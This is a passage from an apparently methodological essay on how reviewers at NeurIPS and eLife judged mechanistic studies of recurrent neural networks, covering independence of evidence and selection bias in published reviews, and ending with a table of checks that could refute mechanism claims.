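The review form may have influenced the reviews somewhat. In 2020 it had separate headings for correctness, clarity, relation to earlier work and reproducibility. Under correctness, two of the four reviewers of the mouse study wrote only "yes". A form that listed a paper's main claims, with a space for the evidence behind each one, would have made a one-word answer harder to give. Reviewers would also have had to decide whether results from the network in the figures could support a claim about recurrent networks in general.

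### When breadth misleads

Reviewer 2 of the sentiment study treated its use of several datasets, models and measures as a sign of quality. It is, but datasets, models and measures each support different claims, and the value of using several depends on how independent they are.

Suppose a claim and its main rival are equally likely at first. An analysis has a 90% chance of supporting the claim if the claim is true, and a 30% chance if the rival is true. One supporting result then raises the odds of the claim to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Three independent supporting results raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if the three analyses rely on the same calculation and always agree, the probability stays at 75%.

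Much of the evidence in the sentiment study comes from the Jacobians at the same fixed points, including the time constants, the directions in which words push the state and the direction in which the network stores the running total. A bad choice of constant input would affect all three at once. Comparing the networks' accuracy with that of a bag-of-words model is a more independent check because it doesn't involve fixed points. In that comparison, the gated networks did better on Yelp reviews than a running total could explain, which is a weakness in the account.

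Each new dataset or architecture requires training a new network, so finding the same mechanism across these networks is evidence that the mechanism is general, at least among sentiment classifiers.

Reviewers of the universality study worried that every way of solving the task might produce the same graph of fixed points. Agreement between networks would then be equally likely whether or not they shared a mechanism, so it would not be evidence of a shared mechanism, even across 2,880 networks. A useful control is to apply the comparison to networks known to solve the task in different ways and see whether it can distinguish them.

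A broad study can also base many of its findings on a small part of what it covers. *Modeling and Simulation of Neocortical Micro- and Mesocircuitry. Part II* describes a large simulation of rat cortex. eLife called the work valuable and the approach solid, but added that many findings came from a much smaller portion of the model, which, together with the broad scope, left their strength "not entirely clear". The same caution applies to the claim in Torre and colleagues' abstract that their solution generalises across three families of hidden Markov model, because they intervened on only one network.

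### Which reviews become public

NeurIPS accepted all three papers, so their reviews are a poor guide to what reviewers object to in general. Suppose 100 submissions make a causal claim without an intervention. Reviewers object to this in 60 of them, and the conference rejects 50 of those 60 and accepts the other 50 submissions. Only 10 of the accepted papers would have a review with the objection, so someone who read only the accepted papers' reviews would conclude that reviewers raise the problem 20% of the time instead of 60%.

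The zeros in the table of requests could partly reflect this. They also come from a small sample, and reviewing may have changed since 2020. Some published reviews are also incomplete. For the sentiment study, the rebuttal to Reviewer 2 responds to suggested improvements that are missing from the published review, including one to add a sentence describing the network as simply counting positive and negative words.

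eLife's system avoids one kind of selection because a study keeps its public reviews even if the evidence turns out to be inadequate. But its editors still choose which submissions to send out. According to *How and why eLife selects papers for peer review*, they consider whether they can find high-quality reviewers and whether the reviews will be valuable to the scientific community. A study with an obvious flaw may never reach that stage, so a shortage of "inadequate" ratings would not show that weak studies are rare.

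### Checks that could refute a claim

A reader who can't rely on scores or ratings can ask what result would have disproved the claim and whether the researchers looked for it. The answer depends on the type of claim.

| Claim | Check | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A simpler description fits the activity | Predict activity under inputs that played no part in the fitting | The errors are no smaller than those from predicting no change |
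| A line attractor stores a value throughout a trial | Stop the input, then push the state along the line and away from it | The value drifts too far within a trial, a push along the line fades, or the state does not return to the line |
| Linear systems explain the computation | Run them in place of the network for whole trials | They give wrong answers where the network gives right ones |
| A unit or direction is necessary at a given time | Remove it at that time, and remove others that are equally active for comparison | The behaviour survives, or the other removals do as much damage |
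| A signal is sufficient | Insert it into a run that lacks it, keeping the state within its normal range | The behaviour does not change |
| The parts of a circuit work independently | Silence one part | Functions assigned to the other parts fail too |
| A reduced model has the original's mechanism | Use the model to predict the effect of an intervention, then carry it out on the original | The original responds differently |
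| All networks trained on a task share a mechanism | Train more networks with new starting weights, sizes and architectures | One of them performs the task in another way, as with the larger GRUs in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences* |
| Agreement between networks reflects what they learned | Apply the same comparison to untrained networks and to ones with different solutions | It finds just as much agreement |
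| A method recovers the true mechanism | Try it where the answer is known, such as the exact optimal filter in *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* | It finds something else |
| A brain area uses the network's mechanism | Publish the predicted effect of an intervention before doing the experiment | The animal responds as a rival account predicts |
| An explanation is complete | Estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, as the Alignment Research Center proposes | Random sampling gives a smaller error in the same computing time |
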